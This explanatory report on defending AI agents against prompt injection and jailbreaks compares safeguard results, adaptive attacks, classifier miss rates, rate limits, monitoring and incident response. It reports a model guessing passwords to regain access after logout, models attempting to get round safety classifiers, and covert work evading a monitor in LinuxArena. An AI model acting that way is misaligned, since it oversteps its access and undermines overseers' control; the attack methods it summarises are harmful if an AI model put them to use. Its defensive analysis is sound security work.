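In July 2026, Anthropic published attack success rates for the same models with and without these safeguards, which were the probes in coding and computer use, and full auto mode in the browser. The table gives the success rate per attempt and the number of scenarios in which any attack succeeded, for models that reasoned before acting.

| Setting | Model | Without safeguards | With safeguards |
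|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, probes | Opus 5 | 0.56%, 13 of 40 | 0.18%, 4 of 40 |
| | Opus 4.8 | 7.03%, 23 of 40 | 2.09%, 15 of 40 |
| | Sonnet 5 | 0.31%, 7 of 40 | 0.09%, 5 of 40 |
| | Mythos 5 | 0.45%, 8 of 40 | 0.41%, 11 of 40 |
| Computer use, probes | Opus 5 | 0.54%, 1 of 14 | 0.25%, 1 of 14 |
| | Opus 4.8 | 7.14%, 7 of 14 | 5.11%, 8 of 14 |
| Browser, auto mode | Opus 5 | 3.70%, 11 of 129 | 0%, 0 of 129 |
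| | Opus 4.8 | 31.5%, 81 of 129 | 0.08%, 1 of 129 |
| | Mythos 5 | 29.7%, 71 of 129 | 0%, 0 of 129 |

In coding, the probes cut successful attacks on Opus 5 by about two thirds, from roughly 45 in 8,000 attempts to 14. On Mythos 5, successes fell only from about 36 to 33, and the attacker broke 11 scenarios with the probes compared with 8 without them. With so few successes, chance could easily explain the three extra scenarios, so these results aren't evidence that the probes made Mythos 5 either safer or less safe. Perhaps the probes fail to recognise the few attacks that work on Mythos 5.

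The probes were also fairly weak in computer use, where more than two thirds of the successful attacks on Opus 4.8 still got through. Safeguards also had a limited effect on the earlier Opus 4.6, lowering the chance of breaking it within 200 attempts from 78.6% to 57.1%, according to VentureBeat.

Auto mode did much better in the browser. Its strongest result was on Opus 4.8, where it had many more successful attacks to stop than on Opus 5. About 406 of 1,290 attempts worked without safeguards, and only one worked with auto mode on. Anthropic's browser filters have improved quickly. In a different browser test in November 2025, Anthropic found that its original safeguards lowered the attack success rate against Opus 4.5 only from 8.0% to 7.6%, while the improved ones lowered it to 1.4%.

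Opus 5's zero, like DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's, does not rule out a real risk. Even if the 129 scenarios were a random sample of real ones, the same $3/n$ rule would give a 95% upper bound of about 2.3% on the true share of breakable scenarios. At that rate, a company that used the agent for 500 different jobs could have 11 that an attacker could break.

The real uncertainty is wider because the scenarios were not a random sample. Anthropic chose the environments and made sure the agent would see each attack, which makes the test harder than ordinary browsing. But its testers made only ten attempts per scenario, while a determined attacker could make hundreds and design them to get past auto mode. The calculation doesn't account for either difference.

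### Whether the layers fail together

Anthropic argues that auto mode is strong because an attack has to get past two separate layers, the probe and the classifier. For an attack to succeed, the probe must miss it, the model must obey it and the classifier must allow the resulting action. The probability is

$$P=m_1\times p\times m_2,$$

where $m_1$ is the share of attacks the probe misses, $p$ is the share of those that the model obeys, and $m_2$ is the share of the resulting actions that the classifier allows. If these were 10%, 3% and 6%, only about one attack in 5,600 would succeed.

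The rates for later layers, however, have to be measured on the attacks that got past the earlier ones. Measuring each rate separately on all attacks and multiplying the results would be a mistake, because an attack that gets past the probe by looking like normal business may get past the model and the classifier for the same reason.

Anthropic's study of 1,053 paid testers shows how much it can matter when defenses miss the same attacks, although it compared people with a classifier rather than two filters. The testers blocked about 15% of the dangerous commands that the auto mode classifier blocked, but only 6 of the 116 (5%) that it allowed. Adding human review to the classifier would have raised the share of dangerous commands blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%. An operator who assumed that the two would fail independently would have expected more than twice that gain.

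### Attackers who adapt to the defence

Developers often test a defence against a fixed set of known attacks. Nasr and colleagues, who included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, argue that these tests are weak evidence of how well a defence would stop an attacker who knows about it and tries to beat it. They attacked 12 published defences with methods tailored to each. Most of these defences had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations.

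For seven of them, a program planted a text, observed how the defended agent reacted, and revised the text, making up to 800 attempts per scenario. The table shows the results for agents running on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The attack success rates are shares of scenarios in AgentDojo, the benchmark also used to test CaMeL.

| Defence | Ordinary tasks completed | Fixed attack | Adaptive attack | Median attempts to first success |
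|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| Spotlighting | 75% | 28% | 99% | 14 |
| Repeating the user's request after the outside text | 73% | 21% | 95% | 14 |
| PromptGuard, a detector | 72% | 26% | 94% | 21 |
| Model Armor, Google's commercial filter | 59% | 28% | 90% | 22 |
| Protect AI, a detector | 39% | 15% | 90% | 30 |
| MELON, which compares two runs of the agent | 58% | 0% | 89% | 20 |
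| PIGuard, a detector | 39% | 0% | 71% | 46 |

MELON and PIGuard are the clearest examples of how tests with fixed attacks overstate a defense's strength. Both stopped every fixed attack, but the adaptive attacker succeeded in most of the same scenarios. Combining several detectors didn't solve the problem either.

The five remaining defences did no better. Against MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist injections, fixed attacks succeeded 2% of the time and adaptive ones 96%. StruQ, which also relies on training, and Data Sentinel, which uses a hidden test question to detect tampering, failed in every case Nasr and colleagues tried. Adaptive attacks also beat RPO and Circuit Breakers, which are mainly defences against jailbreaks, at least 96% of the time.

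Nasr and colleagues also ran a public competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. It had 40 challenges covering several defences and models, and at least one participant beat each challenge. In the 29 scenarios that both people and the program attacked, people collectively broke all 29 and the program broke 69%. Hundreds of people had an advantage over one run of a program, but the best individual also did slightly better than the program, at 75%.

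When attacking the detectors, the program received the confidence score after each attempt, an advantage most real attackers don't have. It needed more attempts against some defences, with the median rising from 13 with no defence to 46 with PIGuard. That could matter if an operator notices and blocks repeated attempts.

The underlying model mattered as well. Without a defence, the program broke 75% of scenarios on GPT-5 Mini, and marking outside text reduced this to 47%. Nasr and colleagues expect that more attempts would have raised the 47% figure. The percentages come from 2025 models and defences, so they don't apply to current products. The gap between fixed and adaptive attacks is the more lasting result because it doesn't depend on one model.

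Few newer defences have faced an equally demanding test. When He and colleagues attacked their own defence, they used programs that revised each attack for around 250 attempts. Anthropic's coding results for its probes come from the July version of Shade, which had practised against earlier models. They therefore don't show how well the probes would have done against the stronger September version. Nasr and colleagues left out CaMeL and similar designs because a fixed plan would have made the attacks fail in most of their scenarios, whatever the wording. That supports David C's advice to put deterministic controls first.

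### When more training attacks give a weaker defence

Developers can generate thousands of adaptive attacks and train a model to resist them, but He et al. found that a larger collection can produce a weaker defence. They ran two automated attack tools, PISmith and RL-Hammer, against Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model. They then trained one copy of the model on each tool's successful attacks and tested both copies with three kinds of attack that neither had seen. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) gives the sizes of the collections.

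| Attack tool | Practice tasks broken | Successful attacks collected | Success of the strongest new attack after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PISmith | 68.75% | 7,132 | 47.5% (19 of 40) |
| RL-Hammer | 33.39% | 4,282 | 27.5% (11 of 40) |

He and colleagues attribute this partly to repetition. A tool that earns a reward for every success tends to find one trick and reuse it. Both tools also reward or adjust for variety, but they measure it by differences in wording, so rephrasing the same trick counts as variety. A model trained on the results may learn to resist that trick very well but few other attacks.

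He and colleagues chose the 40 test tasks because simple attacks had already beaten the untrained model on all of them, so the finding doesn't mean that training made the model worse than no training. A difference of eight tasks is small enough that luck could account for part of it. But the larger collection gave the weaker defence in three of the four set-ups they tried, so luck is less likely to explain the whole pattern.

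Their remedy, PIPETTE, groups attacks by technique and gives the attack tool an extra reward for finding a new technique. It also trains the agent to check whether each action serves the user's request. In tests, attacks that kept adapting succeeded between 0% and 10% of the time on the 40 difficult tasks, depending on the model. The trained Qwen3-4B completed 64.95% of ordinary tasks, slightly more than the 61.86% before training, so it had not become safer simply by abandoning tasks.

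Those are good results, but the defence's designers ran the tests themselves, using small models. Nasr and colleagues' results give reason to wait until someone else has tried to break the defence before relying on it. A buyer whose supplier advertises training on a million attacks should ask how many different techniques those attacks use.

### Tests of commercial filters

Independent evidence on commercial filters is scarce. Nasr and colleagues' test of Google's Model Armor is the closest to what a buyer needs, because it compares the same agent with and without the filter under an adaptive attack. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, the filter lowered the attack success rate only from 100% to 90%. Some of the researchers worked for Google, and Google may have improved the filter since 2025. Nobody seems to have published an independent adaptive test of a commercial gateway.

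Auto mode has faced more outside testing than most products. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to try 72 scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Opus 5, Fable 5 or Sonnet 5 with auto mode on. But even without safeguards, attacks had succeeded against Anthropic's latest models only 0.09% of the time on average, so there was almost nothing for auto mode to stop. Trajectory Labs had developed the attacks against the older Opus 4.7, not against auto mode.

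In the same test, the automatic review in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, lowered the attack success rate against GPT-5.6 Sol from 19.03% to 5.83%, stopping roughly two thirds of the attacks that would have worked. OpenAI has since released a new version. Neither result covers the extra safeguards in the companies' own browser extensions, because Trajectory Labs used its own browser connection.

Willison accepted that auto mode was better than constant requests for approval but wanted more independent confirmation of the claims about prompt injection. Less than three weeks later, the security researcher Johann Rehberger published an attack that got harmful code past auto mode. Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* reports that it worked in three or four of five runs, depending on the version. Five runs are too few to give a reliable rate, but enough to prove that the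 attack is possible. Trajectory Labs' scenarios had not included the attack.

Willison (2026), in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, later agreed with a reader that this was not a classic prompt injection, because the agent never followed hostile instructions. The attack instead misled it about its surroundings. This distinction explains how the attack could succeed despite a score of zero, but the code still runs on the user's machine. Rehberger and Willison both recommend running such agents in a sandbox with restricted network access and no valuable credentials.

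Researchers at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology and ETH Zurich tested an earlier version of auto mode on ambiguous requests rather than attacks. In their 128 scenarios, the user's aim was clear but the request left unclear how far the agent could go, such as which jobs to cancel. Their paper, *Measuring the Permission Gate*, found a much higher miss rate than Anthropic had reported, partly because file edits skipped the classifier. According to BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, auto mode allowed 115 of the 142 actions it should have blocked (81.0%) and blocked 22 of the 111 it should have allowed (19.8%).

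Anthropic's own miss rate was 17% for real cases in which the agent overstepped its instructions. With only 52 actions in the sample, the true rate could plausibly be about 9% to 30%. That is still far below 81%, because researchers deliberately chose difficult cases for the higher figure. The miss rate may be closer to 81% for an operator whose staff give vague instructions than for one whose staff name exactly what the agent may delete.

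Apollo Research, a British AI safety organisation, attacked the classifier with invented cases, and Anthropic then gave the classifier more information about its surroundings. The miss rate on Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%. On a set of attacks that Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. An update that improves a filter overall can still let through an attack that it used to stop.

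### False alarms, delay and cost

A filter that blocks everything would catch every attack, so a miss rate means little without a false alarm rate. In Nasr and colleagues' test, adding either PIGuard or the Protect AI detector reduced the share of ordinary tasks the Gemini agent completed from 74% to 39%. PromptGuard reduced it only to 72%, but stopped few of the fixed attacks. PIGuard resisted the adaptive attacker best, but few companies would accept an agent that fails at nearly half the tasks it used to complete.

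Anthropic tries to avoid this choice by running its classifier in two stages. A quick check gives a yes-or-no answer and errs towards blocking. A slower check runs only on the actions the first one flags, and it reasons about each case before making the final decision.

| | Quick check alone | Both checks |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked, of 10,000 | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real excessive actions missed, of 52 | 6.6% | 17% |
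| Invented data thefts missed, of 1,000 | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The slower check removes about 95% of the false alarms, but it roughly triples the share of thefts that get through. Using two checks saves money because most actions need only the quick one. In August 2026, Anthropic stopped charging most individual and team subscribers for the classifier's extra use of the model. An operator who builds a similar system will have to pay for it, and each check delays the action. MELON is even more expensive because it runs the agent twice.

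At a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, an agent that makes 200 harmless calls in a long session has a 55% chance of at least one false alarm. In Claude Code, a false alarm usually means one retry, because the agent can look for another way to do the job. It can occasionally be more serious. In a few of Rehberger's runs, the agent detected the harmful program and tried to stop it, but auto mode blocked the command.

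False alarms matter even more if a person has to review them. Suppose the shop's support assistant handles 10,000 conversations a day, of which ten contain attacks. A detector that catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags 0.4% of the rest will raise about 49 alarms a day, 40 of them false. If it wrongly flagged 8.5%, it would raise about 850 false alarms a day, and a clerk reviewing them all would soon stop reading carefully.

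The shop can use different settings for different actions. It could use the stricter check when the assistant tries to email a new address, which should be rare and could expose customers' data. For a £10 refund, it could use both stages, since missing a fraudulent claim does less harm than regularly annoying honest customers.

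## Jailbreak safeguards, rate limits and monitoring

Auto mode's classifier mainly checks whether the user authorised an action, so it helps little when the user is the attacker. In that case, the operator depends on the model's refusals, on classifiers that screen for dangerous subjects, and on limits and monitoring that slow repeated attempts and make them easier to notice.

### What a jailbroken agent can do

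Someone who jailbreaks a chatbot without tools gets only text. If the text is a fraudulent letter, they still have to find recipients, send it and deal with the replies. A jailbroken agent with a browser and an email account can do all of that hundreds of times.

The harm also depends on whose access the agent uses. The shop's support assistant uses the operator's access, so a customer who jailbreaks it may be able to reach refunds and other people's orders. Permission limits work well here because the shop decides what the tools can access. A coding agent on the attacker's own computer acts for him with access he already has, and its victims are elsewhere. Narrower permissions help much less there, since he is entitled to run programs on his own machine. Most of the remaining defences are probabilistic.

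A shop's public assistant takes untrusted input from the first message because the shop doesn't know who is typing. Requiring customers to log in gives the shop accounts it can limit and block, but their text remains untrusted because an attacker can open an account too.

### How often agents refuse harmful work

In its July tests of Opus 5, Anthropic gave several models Claude Code's tools and 61 coding requests that break its usage policy, such as writing malware. It ran each request ten times, and Opus 5 refused in 89% of runs. In a second test, Opus 5 acted as an agent operating a computer and refused 93.75% of 112 harmful tasks, which included unauthorised data collection and large-scale abuse. Neither test included the extra safeguards that Anthropic may add in its products.

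| Model | Malicious coding refused | Permitted coding helped | Harmful computer use refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 89.00% | 99.82% | 93.75% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 92.37% | 91.55% | 84.68% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 90.25% | 99.64% | 85.71% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 89.42% | 99.82% | 81.70% |

The middle column covers 61 sensitive but permitted requests, such as testing a website for weaknesses. Sonnet 5 refused malicious coding requests most often, but it also failed to help in about one in twelve permitted runs.

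An 11% failure rate, or about 67 of 610 runs, is high for a safeguard against malware. The risk depends on how the failures were spread across the requests. If they all came from seven requests that Opus 5 always accepted, repeating any of the other 54 would not help an attacker. If every request had the same 11% chance of being accepted on each run, someone who asked ten times would succeed at least once about 69% of the time. The wording of each request was fixed, so the figures don't cover a user who rewords a request after a refusal.

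An operator's system prompt can make harmful responses less common. In September, Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 on harmful chat requests. The model gave a harmless response 94.67% of the time with no system prompt and 99.53% with the system prompt from Anthropic's chat product, which includes safety instructions. Harmful responses were about 11 times as common without that prompt. (Anthropic's grading was strict, and some answers that discouraged the user but gave too much detail were counted as harmful.) A company that builds on the model without this prompt should write comparable instructions, although a user who gets the model to ignore the system prompt will remove their benefit.

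### Classifiers, vetted users and fallback

For the most dangerous subjects, Anthropic adds safeguards that don't depend on the model refusing. Claude Fable and Claude Mythos are the same model with different safeguards. Anyone can use Fable, but organisations must apply to use Mythos and show that they do beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research.

On Fable 5.1, a probe monitors the model's internal activity in all traffic and flags anything related to cyber attacks. A second model examines what the probe flags, and both results determine whether the conversation is blocked. After restoring access to Fable 5 in July, Anthropic described four classes of request that it trains these classifiers to distinguish. In the table, an exploit is a program that takes advantage of a software flaw, and penetration testing means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its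 weaknesses.

| Class | Examples | Intended treatment on Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits | Block until Anthropic has better ways to limit access to known good actors |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools already find | Allow many requests but block a large share as a precaution |
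| Benign | Debugging, secure coding, installing patches | Allow, apart from false alarms |

A security consultant and a criminal may type the same request for an exploit. A classifier that reads only the conversation can't reliably determine who is asking or whether the target's owner has agreed. Vetting can establish both, so Anthropic lifts some blocks for defenders who pass its checks.

Vetting depends on knowing who is using the model. In June the US government barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. A criminal who took over a vetted user's account would inherit its exemptions. An operator who reserves sensitive tools for logged-in staff gets the benefit of vetting on a smaller scale, but someone who took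 over a staff account would get those tools too.

When the classifiers block a request to Fable 5, a weaker model, Opus 4.8, usually answers instead. An attacker then gets no more help than Opus 4.8 would give anyone. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 scored far higher than Opus 4.8 on tests such as exploit development, while Fable 5, with its classifiers on, performed about as well as Opus 4.8. Fallback is also easier on honest users than a refusal, because they still get an answer when a harmless question trips the classifiers.

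Fallback can weaken the defence against outsiders, as it did for Fable 5.1 in the coding test with the stronger Shade. An operator who chooses Fable for its resistance to injection should test it with fallback on and record which model handled each request. If the agent has dangerous tools and the software allows it, stopping the task may be better than letting the weaker model continue.

Anthropic excludes fraud and scams from its cyber classifiers, though it has separate classifiers for some other subjects. The shop therefore can't rely on a ransomware classifier to detect a customer lying about a parcel.

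### How long the safeguards last against experts

The UK's AI Security Institute measures safeguards partly by how long its testers need to find a universal jailbreak, one that works on a wide range of forbidden requests. That time rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. The Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives a 40-fold increase in expert effort between two models released six months apart. That increase applied only to certain kinds of malicious request, and the Institute found vulnerabilities in every system it tested. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on the FAR.AI website, gives times from about 30 minutes to about five hours for what were then different companies' latest models.

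More recent results come from tests of Anthropic's cyber safeguards. Anthropic published the first in June, in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), and the others with its July and September releases.

| Model | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | Over 1,000 hours in an external bug bounty, which rewards people for reporting flaws | No universal jailbreak |
| Opus 5 | About 100 hours by Trajectory Labs | One task completed, with no new universal jailbreak |
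| Opus 5 | About 16 hours by 10a Labs | No task completed |
| Fable 5.1 | About 74 hours and over 6,500 requests by Trajectory Labs | No universal jailbreak, and no working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone |
| Fable 5.1 | Over 6,700 prompts by 10a Labs | Nothing that an attacker could use as a weapon |
| Fable 5.1 | Gray Swan's automated attacker, on 200 harmful or dual-use questions | Useful information on two, both dual-use |

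Finding no universal jailbreak in 74 hours doesn't show that one would take much longer. If testers found one every 25 hours on average, they would still go 74 hours without one about 5% of the time. By the same reasoning, 1,000 hours without one suggests that finding one takes more than about 330 hours on average. But bounty participants vary in skill, and the best may be much faster. The AI Security Institute made progress towards a universal jailbreak of Fable 5 in a brief first test.

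In four of Trajectory Labs' September sessions, the testers got a working exploit, but only with the help of a second, less capable model. Anthropic expects that such models could produce comparable results on their own, which would mean Fable 5.1 added little, but it does not present this as a test result.

The first serious dispute over Fable 5 came within days of its release on 9 June, after researchers at Amazon got it to identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. The US government learned of their report and imposed its export controls on 12 June. Anthropic then found that every model it tested, including much weaker ones, could produce the same demonstration. It still trained a new classifier, which blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. In another early case, covered in SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, an AI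 hacker claimed a jailbreak that Anthropic said was not a real one.

Developers and governments had no agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak was, so Anthropic and several other companies drafted a scale from 0 to 4. The score depends on how much the jailbreak lets an attacker do beyond what existing tools allow, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little work it needs, and how easily someone could obtain it. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools scores 0, regardless of the other three factors.

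That suits a developer deciding what to fix first, but it would mislead an operator. A customer who talks the shop's assistant into an undeserved refund gains no new hacking ability, yet the shop loses money each time. The operator should judge a jailbreak by the worst action it allows with the connected tools.

### What the safeguards block by mistake

Anthropic blocks some requests that are probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones get through, and it made this safety margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. At launch, the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions. That figure is an average across all users and includes justified blocks as well as false alarms, so a team doing security work can expect many more interruptions. The classifier that stopped Amazon's technique added to these interruptions by flagging more routine coding and debugging.

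Fable and Mythos share a model, so the gap between their scores measures how much the safeguards reduce performance. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) reports a gap of 5.1 points between Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work. The cyber safeguards caused the loss on tasks unrelated to cyber attacks.

Anthropic has been narrowing what its safeguards block. In August it cut biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false alarms, while still barring work such as virology and toxicology, according to *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026). A cut that large suggests most of the original blocks stopped work Anthropic was willing to allow. Fable 5.1 also blocks much less defensive coding than Fable 5. It still blocks more than Opus 5 because Anthropic wants a wider safety margin for a model with stronger cyber skills.

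### What fewer attempts buy

A safeguard that occasionally fails is much weaker against someone who can keep trying. On the earlier Gray Swan benchmark, since retired, attackers succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 in 4.7% of cases within one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within 100. Rate limits restrict how often an attacker can try.

A quota that cut an attacker from 100 attempts to ten would therefore nearly halve his chance of success. Cutting him from ten attempts to one would reduce it by a factor of seven. Most of the protection comes from very low limits, which honest users would find intolerable on every message. A customer may need 20 messages to sort out a lost parcel, but seldom needs to claim a second refund for it, so the shop should set a generous limit on conversation and a strict one on refund claims.

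| Quota on | What it restricts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | Automated searches for an attack that works | Honest users may need more requests than an attacker does |
| Failed attempts | People who learn from each refusal | It counts only the failures that the software notices |
| Tool calls | Bulk theft and endless retries | One call may do all the harm |
| Spending | The total loss from a claim that works repeatedly | An attacker can use up the allowance |

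A limit on failed attempts is the most precise of these, but it depends on a detector. Suppose the software suspends an account after three flagged messages, and the detector flags a share $d$ of failed attacks. If each attempt has the same independent chance of being flagged and none succeeds first, the attacker gets an average of $3/d$ attempts. That is six if the detector flags half of them and 30 if it flags a tenth.

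Waiting for three alarms before suspending a customer also protects honest customers. If the detector wrongly flags 0.4% of harmless messages, a customer who sends 20 has about a one in 14,000 chance of suspension. At a false alarm rate of 8.5%, the chance is about 24%. These calculations assume false alarms are independent, but a customer with an unusual problem might set off several in a row. Suspension should therefore transfer the customer to a clerk rather than block them from getting help.

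### How attackers get round quotas

Someone with ten accounts and ten attempts on each has 100 attempts. A quota per account therefore limits an attacker more when it is harder to open another account. The shop could accept refund claims only on paid orders, and count them by payment card and delivery address as well as by account. A free anonymous service can count little except network addresses, which many honest people may share and an attacker can change.

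Quotas do even less against an attack that reaches each agent only once. Anthropic warns that a single hostile web page or shared document can compromise any agent that processes it. If 5,000 agents each read such a page once, then at the single-attempt rates from July's benchmark, about ten would follow its instructions if they all ran on Opus 5, and about 155 if they all ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. No user's quota would run out, because each user's agent would have encountered only one attack.

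The actual number of agents fooled would probably be further from the average, because those rates cover many different attacks and the page contains only one. That attack might fool almost none of the agents or most of them, and an attacker who can first test attacks on his own copy of the agent will pick one that works. The counting has to happen in a system that covers all the agents, such as an operator's gateway or the model developer's systems, where software could detect the same suspicious passage in many sessions and block the page for everyone.

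### What to record and which signs to watch

An investigator needs to find out how an attack got in and what it reached, and the agent's replies seldom show either. The records below would have helped investigate the attacks on Cline, Copilot and the other systems described earlier. The choice of signs is a judgement, and nobody seems to have tested this set as a whole.

| Record | Sign to watch for | First response |
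|---|---|---|
| Account, session, and the model that answered | Many new accounts sending nearly identical requests | Require a login or payment, and suspend the group |
| Incoming text and its source | The same suspicious passage in many sessions | Block the source for every agent |
| Each tool call, its details, and whether it succeeded | A run of failed or refused calls, or calls unrelated to the request | Pause the session |
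| Recipients and web addresses | A destination the agent has never used, or an address with a long string of data in it | Cut the connection |
| Changes to memory and files | A note that tells the agent whom to trust or what to do | Quarantine the note and the session that wrote it |
| Use of credentials | A login from an unfamiliar machine | Revoke the credential |

Failed calls are worth monitoring even when nobody is attacking. During Anthropic's internal use of an unfinished version of Opus 5, a service accidentally logged the model out, and the model tried to get back in by guessing common passwords. Honest mistakes also cause failed calls, so a single failure is weak evidence of a problem.

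There is little published evidence on how well monitoring detects trouble. Anthropic monitored its own staff's use of Opus 5 and caught attempts to get round safety classifiers or network restrictions and, more rarely, to get into a service illegitimately. These attempts occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 monitored outputs, so a person reading a sample would almost certainly have missed them. The result shows that automated monitoring can find rare events, but not how many it missed.

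LinuxArena, a harder test, measures whether a model can work covertly while another model monitors it. Against a monitor running on Opus 4.8, Mythos 5.1 succeeded undetected in 22% of runs without reasoning and 13.9% with it. In some of the other runs, the model may have failed at the task rather than been caught, so the monitor's catch rate could be lower than these figures suggest. A hijacked agent may also behave differently from one that is trying to hide.

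Even a weak monitor is useful against persistent attackers. If it has an independent 5% chance of detecting each failed attempt, an attacker who fails 100 times has less than a 1% chance of going undetected. An attacker who fails only ten times has about a 60% chance of going undetected, and one who succeeds on the first attempt produces no failures for the monitor to detect.

Most operators will need a model to read the logs because there are too many for people to read. That model will also read the attackers' text, so it should only be able to raise an alarm. Otherwise, an attacker could hijack the monitor too.

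### Who responds, and in what order

The operator should name someone who can switch off a tool without approval, and decide what the software does when that person is unavailable. The attacker who repeats a £40 refund claim 200 times in a weekend, about four times an hour, would take £8,000 from the shop. If the tenth similar claim raised an alarm and someone suspended refunds an hour later, the shop would lose only about £560. But if nobody saw the alarm until Monday, it would save nothing. The software should therefore suspend refunds automatically and leave the rest of the assistant running.

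When an agent may have obeyed an attacker, a sensible order is:

1. Suspend the tools that can send data or change anything, and preserve the logs.
2. Revoke every credential the agent could reach, including those it had no reason to use. An attacker can use a stolen credential without the agent, as in the Cline case.
3. Find the hostile text, block its source, and list every session and agent that read it.
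4. Restore the agent's memory and any files it could write to from a copy made before the text arrived.
5. Replay the attack on a test copy before reconnecting the tools.

If the operator cleans the memory before blocking the source, the agent may read the same message again and save the same note. Changing the password doesn't remove the note. If the software labels each note with its session and source, the operator can delete only the tainted ones. Otherwise the operator has to restore or wipe the whole memory, and users lose what the agent had legitimately learned about them. Cleaning the memory doesn't recover stolen data or undo a sent email, so someone also has to warn the people affected.

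An operator can't repair the model, so it should know how to report a jailbreak to the developer and be able to run without the agent until a fix arrives. For jailbreaks of Fable 5, Anthropic said in June that it was creating a team to monitor the main reporting channels around the clock. It promised to start deploying preliminary fixes for the most severe class of jailbreaks as soon as it had confirmed them.

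### Monitoring and privacy

A complete log helps investigators, but it is also an attractive target for thieves because it contains everything users told the assistant and everything strangers sent those users.

Anthropic faced this conflict when it released Fable 5, because some of its business customers had arranged for it to keep none of their data. Since 9 June 2026, it has required 30-day retention of prompts and outputs for Fable, Mythos and any later models it considers similarly capable. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains the requirement by noting that some misuse shows up only across many requests. Someone may send hundreds of slight variations of one prompt, or spread an espionage campaign over many conversations, and a classifier that examines one request at a time could miss the pattern.

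By default, Anthropic's staff can't read the retained conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can open one in limited circumstances, such as when an automated system flags it. Each access goes into a log that the reviewers can't alter. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires otherwise.

Companies complained that the 30-day data retention rule made it hard to use the models with sensitive information. Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, reported in September that Anthropic was backing away from the rule and planned a system that would eventually offer the privacy of keeping no data. Organisations can use Fable without retention if Anthropic has told them they are eligible, but others must still accept the 30 days.

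An operator faces the same choice with its own logs, and can reduce the conflict by keeping different records for different periods. It might keep the full text for 30 days, and the tool calls, destinations and a hash of each incoming message for a year. Matching hashes would show, without anyone reading the mail, that the same hostile email had reached a thousand mailboxes, although a copy with one word changed would not match. If the operator discovered an attack 40 days after it happened, it could still work out what the agent did and where the data went, but might never learn what the message said.
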